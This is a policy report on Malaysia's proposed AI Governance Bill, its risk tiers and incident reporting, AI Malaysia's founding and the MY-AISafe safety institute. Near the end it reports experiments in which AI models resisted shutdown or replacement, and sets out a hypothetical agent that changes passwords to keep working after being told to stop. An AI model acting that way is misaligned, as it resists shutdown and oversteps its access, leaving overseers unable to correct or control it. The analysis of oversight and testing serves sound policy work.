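The Bill would apply because the hospital is established in Malaysia and uses the system there. The foreign company is a Developer, since it trained the model and set its limits. The hospital is the Deployer, since it chose to use the system and decided how much weight staff should give to the rankings. If the hospital's engineers had changed the score at which a patient counts as urgent, the hospital could be a Developer as well.

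The system falls in Tier 2 because a wrong ranking can foreseeably kill or injure someone. It is not in the banned tier because nobody intended harm. Access Partnership also names clinical care among the uses the paper seems to regard as high-risk. The hospital would therefore need, among other things, a risk assessment, regular monitoring and a member of staff who can overrule the ranking, as the nurse did.

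The patient came to no harm, but the event is a near miss and someone must report it. They would report that the system ranked a cardiac patient too low, that the delay could have killed him, and that a nurse corrected the error. They would also include any further containment, such as a return to manual ranking, the cause, if known, and the repair.

It is unclear whether the hospital and the company would both have to report, or how soon. The hospital knows what happened that night, but the company is better placed to find out why, so the hospital would be wise to require the company's help in its contract. The patient could complain to the Authority himself. If the Health Ministry became a Sectoral Lead with its own reporting channel, the report might go to the ministry first. If the foreign company refused to cooperate, the Authority's easiest option might be to direct the hospital to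 stop using the system.

### Problems with the tiers

Other cases are harder to classify than the hospital's, because the Tier 1 ban depends entirely on intent. A fraudster who clones a voice with an ordinary speech program intends harm, but the program's developer does not. Read literally, the Bill would ban the program itself because of the fraudster's intent, which is almost certainly not the aim. If the ban covers only the fraudster's use of the program, it adds little, because fraud is already a crime. The ban would matter most for tools built specifically to do harm.

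The opposite case, which is more serious, is that a company might release a very dangerous system knowing the risk but not wanting anyone to get hurt. That system would be in Tier 2 with the hospital's triage tool, and no degree of danger would be enough on its own to ban it. The European Union's AI Act instead bans specific practices, such as social scoring. When Rodziah asked whether Malaysia would adopt the EU's risk categories, Anwar confirmed only that there would be a classification.

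Tier 2 could also become very wide. In Malaysia "written law" normally includes state laws and by-laws as well as Acts of Parliament. A route planner that might send a lorry down a restricted road creates a risk of breaking such a law, as does a text generator that might reproduce a copyrighted passage. Media Selangor's *AI Governance Bill mandates risk management, accountability* (2026) reports that Wilson said in February that the Bill's risk assessments and audits would help the authorities find systems that infringe copyright. If every possible breach counts, most useful AI systems are high-risk, and the lighter rules of Tier 3 will apply to very few.

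The drafters could prevent this. Tier 3 covers systems with no foreseeable "material" harm, and that word could exclude trivial breaches. The drafters could also use the likelihood and severity tests to decide a system's tier, or limit the fourth harm to serious offences.

The list omits some harms that worry the public, including psychological harm and financial loss. A hiring program that unfairly rejects good candidates might cause none of the four listed harms, although Access Partnership names employment among the likely high-risk uses.

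### Children's chatbots

Psychological harm has become more important since the consultation closed. The ministry said the Bill would require companies that make chatbots and apps for children to design them to be safe from the outset (The Star, *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry*, 6 October 2026). Companies would also have to assess the risks regularly and filter out harmful material.

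On 24 November Gobind told Parliament that the government was working on "crisis protocols" and mandatory response mechanisms for high-risk areas. He mentioned the danger that children could become emotionally dependent on AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. The ministry would use incident reports to find patterns of risk and improve the safeguards over time, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). The ministry would also work with the Health Ministry on mental health and with the Women, Family and Community Development Ministry on social protection.

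These plans do not fit easily into the July scheme. Emotional dependence is not death, injury or loss of liberty, and a chatbot can encourage it without breaking any law. The government will need to either lengthen the list of harms or write separate rules for children's products. The rule announced in October applies to products "aimed at children", but many children use chatbots made for adults. The Bill could miss much of the problem unless it also covers general chatbots that children are likely to use.

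### Objections from business, lawyers and civil society

Companies' first concern is the Bill's reach. Access Partnership warned that it could apply to foreign AI companies, cloud services and global platforms because their Malaysian customers count as Deployers. The consultancy has a commercial interest in alarming such companies, and its article ends with an invitation to contact its staff, but the law firms read the scope the same way. The ministry does not seem to have replied publicly. However, the case for the wide scope is strong, because much of the AI that Malaysians use comes from abroad and a law limited to local developers would not cover it.

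Access Partnership fears that Sectoral Leads will impose different obligations in different industries. In January, the lawyer Thulasy Suppiah had already said it was complex to align enforcement without overlaps or gaps. Gobind has responded that the Bill would coordinate existing regulators without replacing them, and in November he added that its reporting mechanisms would connect to existing channels to avoid duplication. This addresses the overlaps, but a strict regulator and a lenient one could still interpret the same national rules differently, and only the Central AI Authority could correct that.

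The software industry's objections are more technical. BSA (2026), a trade association whose members sell AI and cloud services to businesses, asked NAIO for clearer definitions of the regulated parties, protection for confidential technical information, and incident reporting only for high-risk uses. The last request has some merit, since reports of every minor fault could make serious ones harder to spot. But a system may be wrongly classed as low-risk, and a report of a near miss is one of the few ways the Authority would find out.

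BSA also wanted a further consultation on the text of the Bill. The public had three weeks to respond to a paper that contained no draft law, while Access Partnership's timetable includes a closed-door consultation with industry in June. The ministry does not seem to have answered complaints about the short period or promised to publish a draft for comment. The select committee that Anwar promised would let members of parliament examine the Bill but would not replace a public consultation.

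Civil society groups had made their demands before the consultation. In *Leading Regional AI Governance* (2025), the Malaysian transparency group Sinar Project called for an independent body to oversee AI safety, a public register of AI systems, a way to track complaints and their redress, and proactive disclosure of information. The July proposals meet some of these demands with an Authority, a complaints channel and a store of incident records, but the law firms' accounts mention no register and no guarantee that the Authority would be independent of the ministry. The accounts also leave unclear whether the public could read the incident records. If not, a patient like the one in the hospital example would have no way of knowing whether the same system had failed before.

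## AI Malaysia, its new leaders and what officials say about AI risk, 2026

On 28 July 2026, while the AI Governance Bill was still out for consultation, Anwar launched AI Malaysia Berhad, a company under the Ministry of Digital that took over the work of NAIO, the office behind the bill. ("Berhad" marks a public company in Malaysia, though not necessarily a listed one.) Becoming a company made the office permanent and took it out of MyDIGITAL Corporation, but gave it no power to make companies or ministries obey it.

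### From office to company

The government had planned to incubate NAIO for 12 months, so the change came about seven and a half months late. Ministers do not seem to have explained the delay. When Gobind announced the date in June, he said only that Anwar had chosen it, according to Bernama. The government may have wanted to launch the company together with the action plan, which was also late and which the company exists largely to carry out.

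AI Malaysia's FAQ lists six functions. Five resemble NAIO's old work: strategy, carrying out the action plan, governance, international partnerships and building skills. The sixth, the Malaysia AI Safety Institute, is new. The company also promises a "broader mandate" and "greater operational agility" than NAIO had. It will monitor progress across ministries and try to settle problems that involve several of them.

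In 2024 Marcellus said that NAIO might become a statutory body with power to regulate. The government chose a company instead, which it could set up without an Act of Parliament. Government companies can also usually hire specialists more freely than ministries can, and attracting specialists is one of AI Malaysia's stated aims. But a company has no legal power over anyone who has not signed a contract with it.

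Gobind had said in June that permanent status would give the office authority to "oversee and coordinate" AI affairs. That authority seems to be administrative and to rest on the backing of the prime minister and the Cabinet. AI Malaysia's *AI Governance & Policy* confirms that the country has no dedicated AI law and lists five existing Acts that may apply, which cover personal data, cybersecurity, copyright, communications and online safety. Other bodies enforce all five. If a ministry refuses to share data for one of the 28 initiatives, AI Malaysia can take the matter to Gobind, but it cannot order the ministry to comply.

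The company does not seem to have published its budget or the size of its staff. The last known budget figure is the RM18.1 million that NAIO received for 2026. Gobind gave a few clues about the staff in June, when he mentioned a department inside NAIO that was drafting the governance framework and a "standard office" in Cyberjaya, which may be the team behind MY-AI Standards.

### The board and its chair

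The board first met on 11 September, more than six weeks after the launch. It approved a charter and interim limits of authority, which set out who in the company can make which decisions, according to Astro Awani's *Tadbir urus AI perlu pacu, bukan halang inovasi* (2026). The two documents and the names of the other directors do not seem to be public.

Gobind chairs the board of MyDIGITAL Corporation, but Aireen Omar, a business executive, chairs AI Malaysia. She was chief executive of the airline AirAsia Berhad and later deputy group chief executive for digital and technology. She then moved to the investment side of AirAsia's parent company, Capital A, and headed its payments business, BigPay, according to the World Economic Forum's *Aireen Omar*. Having a chair from outside politics makes AI Malaysia slightly more independent of the minister, although it remains in his portfolio.

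The day after the meeting, Aireen said the board would not be a passive observer. She wanted the company to move fast, carry out its plans with discipline and produce real economic and social results. AI Malaysia said its current priorities were the Bill, the safety institute and the action plan.

In the same statement, AI Malaysia listed a Public Sector AI Impact Study and an AI Dataset Readiness Guidebook among the NAIO work it would continue. NAIO therefore did at least some work on the impact study and datasets it promised in 2024, though neither document is easy to find in public.

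### A new chief executive

Arzumy Md Yusof became chief executive on 23 November 2026, nearly four months after the launch. Arzumy had been chief executive of Fave Asia Technologies and chief technology officer of Fave Group, which belongs to the payments company Pine Labs. According to Astro Awani's *AI Malaysia lantik Arzumy Md Yusof sebagai Ketua Pegawai Eksekutif*, Arzumy has worked in technology and business for more than 20 years and was on the founding teams of several Malaysian technology companies, including the payments service Billplz and the media site SAYS.

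AI Malaysia set three priorities for the new chief executive: AI governance, AI safety and the AI economy. Arzumy's experience best fits the AI economy, because building digital products and running engineering teams in several countries is useful preparation for getting companies to adopt AI. Neither Arzumy's published biography nor Aireen's mentions work in regulation or AI safety research, so who heads the safety institute will matter a good deal. AI Malaysia does not seem to have announced a head for it.

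It is not clear when Majid stopped leading the office. A conference biography by the AI, Data & Analytics Network lists Majid as head of NAIO for a session on 20 November. The year is missing but is probably 2025, since NAIO had not opened in November 2024 and had a new name by November 2026. The announcement of Arzumy's appointment does not mention Majid or an interim chief executive. Majid may have stayed until November, or someone else may have run the company while it looked for a permanent leader.

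Four days after Arzumy started, the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation, a government agency that promotes the digital economy, appointed Marcellus chief executive, according to The Star's *MDEC appoints Adrian Marcellus as CEO* (2026). MyDIGITAL Corporation does not seem to have named a successor by early December. Of the three people most responsible for NAIO at its launch, only Gobind is staying in the same post.

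### The Malaysia AI Safety Institute

The think tank ISIS Malaysia recommended a safety institute in its *AI Governance white paper* (2024), at about the time NAIO was set up. It also recommended a policymaking body, a review of gaps in the law and a centre for data governance and ethics. The government announced the institute at the July 2026 launch. Its short name is MY-AISafe, and officials also call it the "MY-AISafe initiative".

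MY-AISafe's two main tasks are technical research and advice. It will study and test AI systems for safety risks, develop methods for evaluating them, and write safety standards for the sectors that need them. According to GovInsider, the institute will also help regulators and organisations evaluate and manage the risks of adopting AI, and will work with universities, companies and government agencies.

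This remit is wider than that of some institutes abroad. Khoo (2025), in *How Malaysia could take the lead in ASEAN AI Safe*, describes an AI safety institute as a state-backed body that evaluates the most advanced AI models and tries to ensure they are safe. MY-AISafe could do this, but it could also spend most of its time helping banks and hospitals check products they have bought. The second kind of work is easier to start and would help more Malaysian organisations right away, but the government would learn much less from it about what the most capable models might do.

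So far, MY-AISafe is mostly a plan. On 24 November Gobind told Parliament that the government was still developing it, according to Xinhua. The government does not seem to have announced MY-AISafe's staff or budget, published any tests, or signed agreements with foreign institutes or AI companies. Four months is a short time to build a laboratory, so the lack of test results is not surprising, but it would be more reasonable to expect a named director and a budget by now.

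Two neighbours went about it differently. Singapore gave the job to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre, which works with the country's infocomm regulator, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute. Australia takes part in joint tests with other countries, which have covered how AI performs in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud. It also has memorandums of understanding with leading AI companies, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science*. (An AI agent is a system that can carry out a series of steps on its own, such as sending emails or changing files.)

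Joint tests would be a sensible start for Malaysia, because a small team could learn from more experienced ones. Malaysia might be able to take part in them through the ASEAN AI Safety Network. MyDIGITAL said in October 2025 that Malaysia hopes to host a permanent secretariat for the network. But a secretariat arranges cooperation, and the network's members would still need people who can test models.

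### What the office has said about risk

Majid gave the fullest account of risk from inside NAIO in 2025, in an interview with GovInsider at its Festival of Innovation. Majid wanted NAIO to promote adoption and strengthen regulation together, in a "structured yet flexible regulatory environment", and believed clear rules would reassure investors and help the public accept AI. NAIO was also using scenario planning to prepare for future problems.

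Majid listed six possible disruptions: rapid technological change, ethical concerns, cyberattacks, conflicting rules around the world, job losses and environmental damage. The worry was that these would slow adoption, erode public trust and make it harder for companies to comply with the rules. He did not list AI systems that act against their users' wishes, but NAIO's draft action plan later that year warned of "disruptive autonomy" from artificial general intelligence.

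AI Malaysia similarly said in its statement of 12 September 2026 that governance and safety should make innovation and responsible adoption easier, because businesses and public bodies will use AI more widely if they have confidence in it. This is true of many risks; for example, a hospital is more likely to buy a diagnostic tool that an independent team has tested. But the argument is weaker when safety requires delaying or withdrawing a useful product, and AI Malaysia has not said what it would do in that case.

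### What the prime minister and the minister have said

Before the action plan came out, a member of parliament asked Gobind whether the government had considered "kill switch" measures for AI used in cybersecurity. He did not commit to any, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia in final stages of National AI Action Plan*. He said the government was setting up structures to identify new risks and would enforce existing laws through NAIO and a data committee. NAIO had no enforcement powers, so he presumably meant it would coordinate the bodies that did. He also named human oversight as one of the plan's principles.

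In the spring of 2026 Gobind's ministry was more concerned with fraud. He warned that scams had become "industrialised", and Malaysians had lost RM2.77 billion to online fraud in 2025, according to Twentytwo13's *How Malaysia is building the ‘trust infrastructure’ for AI*. CyberSecurity Malaysia and Universiti Kebangsaan Malaysia, a public university, were finishing a tool to let enforcement agencies check images and videos for deepfakes in real time.

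At the launch of AI Malaysia on 28 July, Anwar said the country had to balance progress in AI with preserving human values and national identity, according to Xinhua's *Technology, AI advances must be balanced with human values, national identity* (2026). He had raised a similar concern at the launch of NAIO, about software that reflects only foreign perspectives. His remedy was education, starting with AI lessons in schools and better training for teachers. He also said, "We cannot reject AI because of these risks." Gobind told the same audience that Malaysia needed a place where different sectors could discuss the risks they face.

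On 28 October Gobind raised a different kind of risk while closing his ministry's part of the 2027 budget debate in the Dewan Rakyat, the lower house of Parliament. He said the government was aware of the risks of autonomous AI, including systems that act against human instructions and avoid being shut down, "as reported by Anthropic", the American company that makes the Claude models. He said these risks called for stronger AI ethics and safety to protect national sovereignty, according to Astro Awani.

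Gobind did not name a report, but he probably meant Anthropic's experiments in which AI models in invented workplace scenarios sometimes disobeyed instructions or took harmful steps to avoid being replaced.

Researchers call this kind of problem loss of control. It was a notable subject for a Malaysian minister to raise, since most official statements until then had been about jobs, fraud, privacy or culture. Gobind discussed it only briefly before turning to impersonation and false information, which the Bill is also meant to address. For technical support, he pointed to MY-AISafe, the voluntary code of ethics and MY-AI Standards.

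When another member, Willie Mongin, asked about teaching schoolchildren the risks of AI, Gobind offered to work with other ministries on lessons.

In his next major statement, to Parliament on 24 November, he promised the crisis protocols and warned that children could become emotionally dependent on AI companions. Many parents already know this danger, and it gives the government a more immediate reason to act than experiments in an American laboratory do.

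### Would the measures cover loss of control?

The Bill would cover some cases. Suppose a company in Penang lets an AI agent manage its servers. An engineer tells the agent to stop, but the agent changes the passwords so it can finish its task. The engineer cuts the power and nobody gets hurt.

The company might have to report this as a near miss, but only if the harm it avoided is of a kind the Bill recognises. Rahmat Lim & Partners list four kinds, and losing control of a system is not among them. The company would have to decide whether the agent could have gone on to kill or injure someone, deprive someone of liberty, or break a law. Changing passwords without permission can be a crime when a person does it, but it is less clear whether software can break a law. The ministry was still studying questions of intent and legal capacity in January.

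The drafters could remove the doubt by requiring reports of any attempt to evade human control, even if it threatens none of the listed harms. This would not require a new approach, because the list of harms is only a baseline.

The risk tiers help less. Nobody intended the Penang agent to do harm, so it would belong in Tier 2 at most. Tier 2 would require the company to have human oversight and monitoring, which are the right duties for this problem. The consultation paper also describes a Deployer as someone who may control a system's suspension or withdrawal, so the law could sensibly require every Deployer of a powerful agent to keep a working way to turn it off. Neither law firm that summarised the paper reports such a rule.

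Even a strict duty to report only works if someone notices the problem. Anthropic found the behaviour Gobind described because its researchers built tests to provoke it. A Malaysian company that uses an agent for routine work would be unlikely to run such tests, and might find nothing to report if the agent hid what it was doing. MY-AISafe, the most relevant of the three measures Gobind named, could fill this gap. The code of ethics and the standards platform are voluntary, and neither provides a way to find out how a particular model behaves.

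Testing for loss of control would take skilled staff and, ideally, cooperation from the companies that make the models. Malaysian researchers can already test any model that is on sale, but they would need an agreement like Australia's to examine one before its release or with its safeguards off. Without such agreements, Malaysia will have to rely on what foreign companies and institutes choose to publish, as Gobind did in October.

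The Bill's reach is also limited. It would apply to foreign models that people use in Malaysia, but not to a model that escapes its developers' control in a laboratory abroad before anyone in Malaysia can use it. It also exempts systems used solely for defence or security, where a loss of control could be especially dangerous. Under the present proposals, Malaysia could record and respond to some failures of control within its borders, but could do little to prevent the most serious ones.

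### Promoting AI and testing its safety

AI Malaysia is responsible for both the action plan and the safety institute, which makes practical sense. Malaysia has few specialists in AI safety, and two separate bodies would compete for them. The people who help hospitals and ministries adopt AI also see where it goes wrong, and can tell the colleagues who design tests. AI Malaysia also has its own interest in honest testing, because a public failure in a government AI system could set back adoption for years. MyDIGITAL's *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026) treats the institute as a way to build public trust.

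Other countries also put safety work close to economic policy. Australia's institute belongs to its industry department, and Singapore's partner regulator also helps develop the technology sector. MY-AISafe's announced task is to test and advise, and it has no power to approve or ban products, so the conflict is milder than it would be for a regulator.

The first argument against is that AI Malaysia has to help meet the action plan's targets for growth and jobs, mostly through wider use of AI. If its institute found a serious fault in a system that several ministries were about to introduce, publishing the result could delay one of the company's own projects and embarrass the minister who oversees it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among NAIO's first partners, and their products are obvious candidates for testing. Even if nobody ordered a cover-up, managers could give the institute less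 money, steer it towards easier questions or keep a difficult report in draft.

The United States had a version of this problem with nuclear power. Its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety, and critics complained that safety came second. Congress split the commission's work between two new agencies in 1974. The comparison is imperfect because the commission had legal powers that MY-AISafe lacks, but the institute has the same conflict of interest.

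Malaysia could keep MY-AISafe inside AI Malaysia and still protect the institute's independence. It could give the institute a separate budget and a director who reports directly to the board, and let it publish results without approval from the people running the action plan. It could also ask outside experts to test any system that AI Malaysia had sponsored. These steps would be easier to take while the institute is still small than after it has projects and partners to defend. The government has not announced any of them. They would become more urgent if Parliament made AI Malaysia the Central AI Authority, because the same company would then promote AI systems, test them and investigate their failures.
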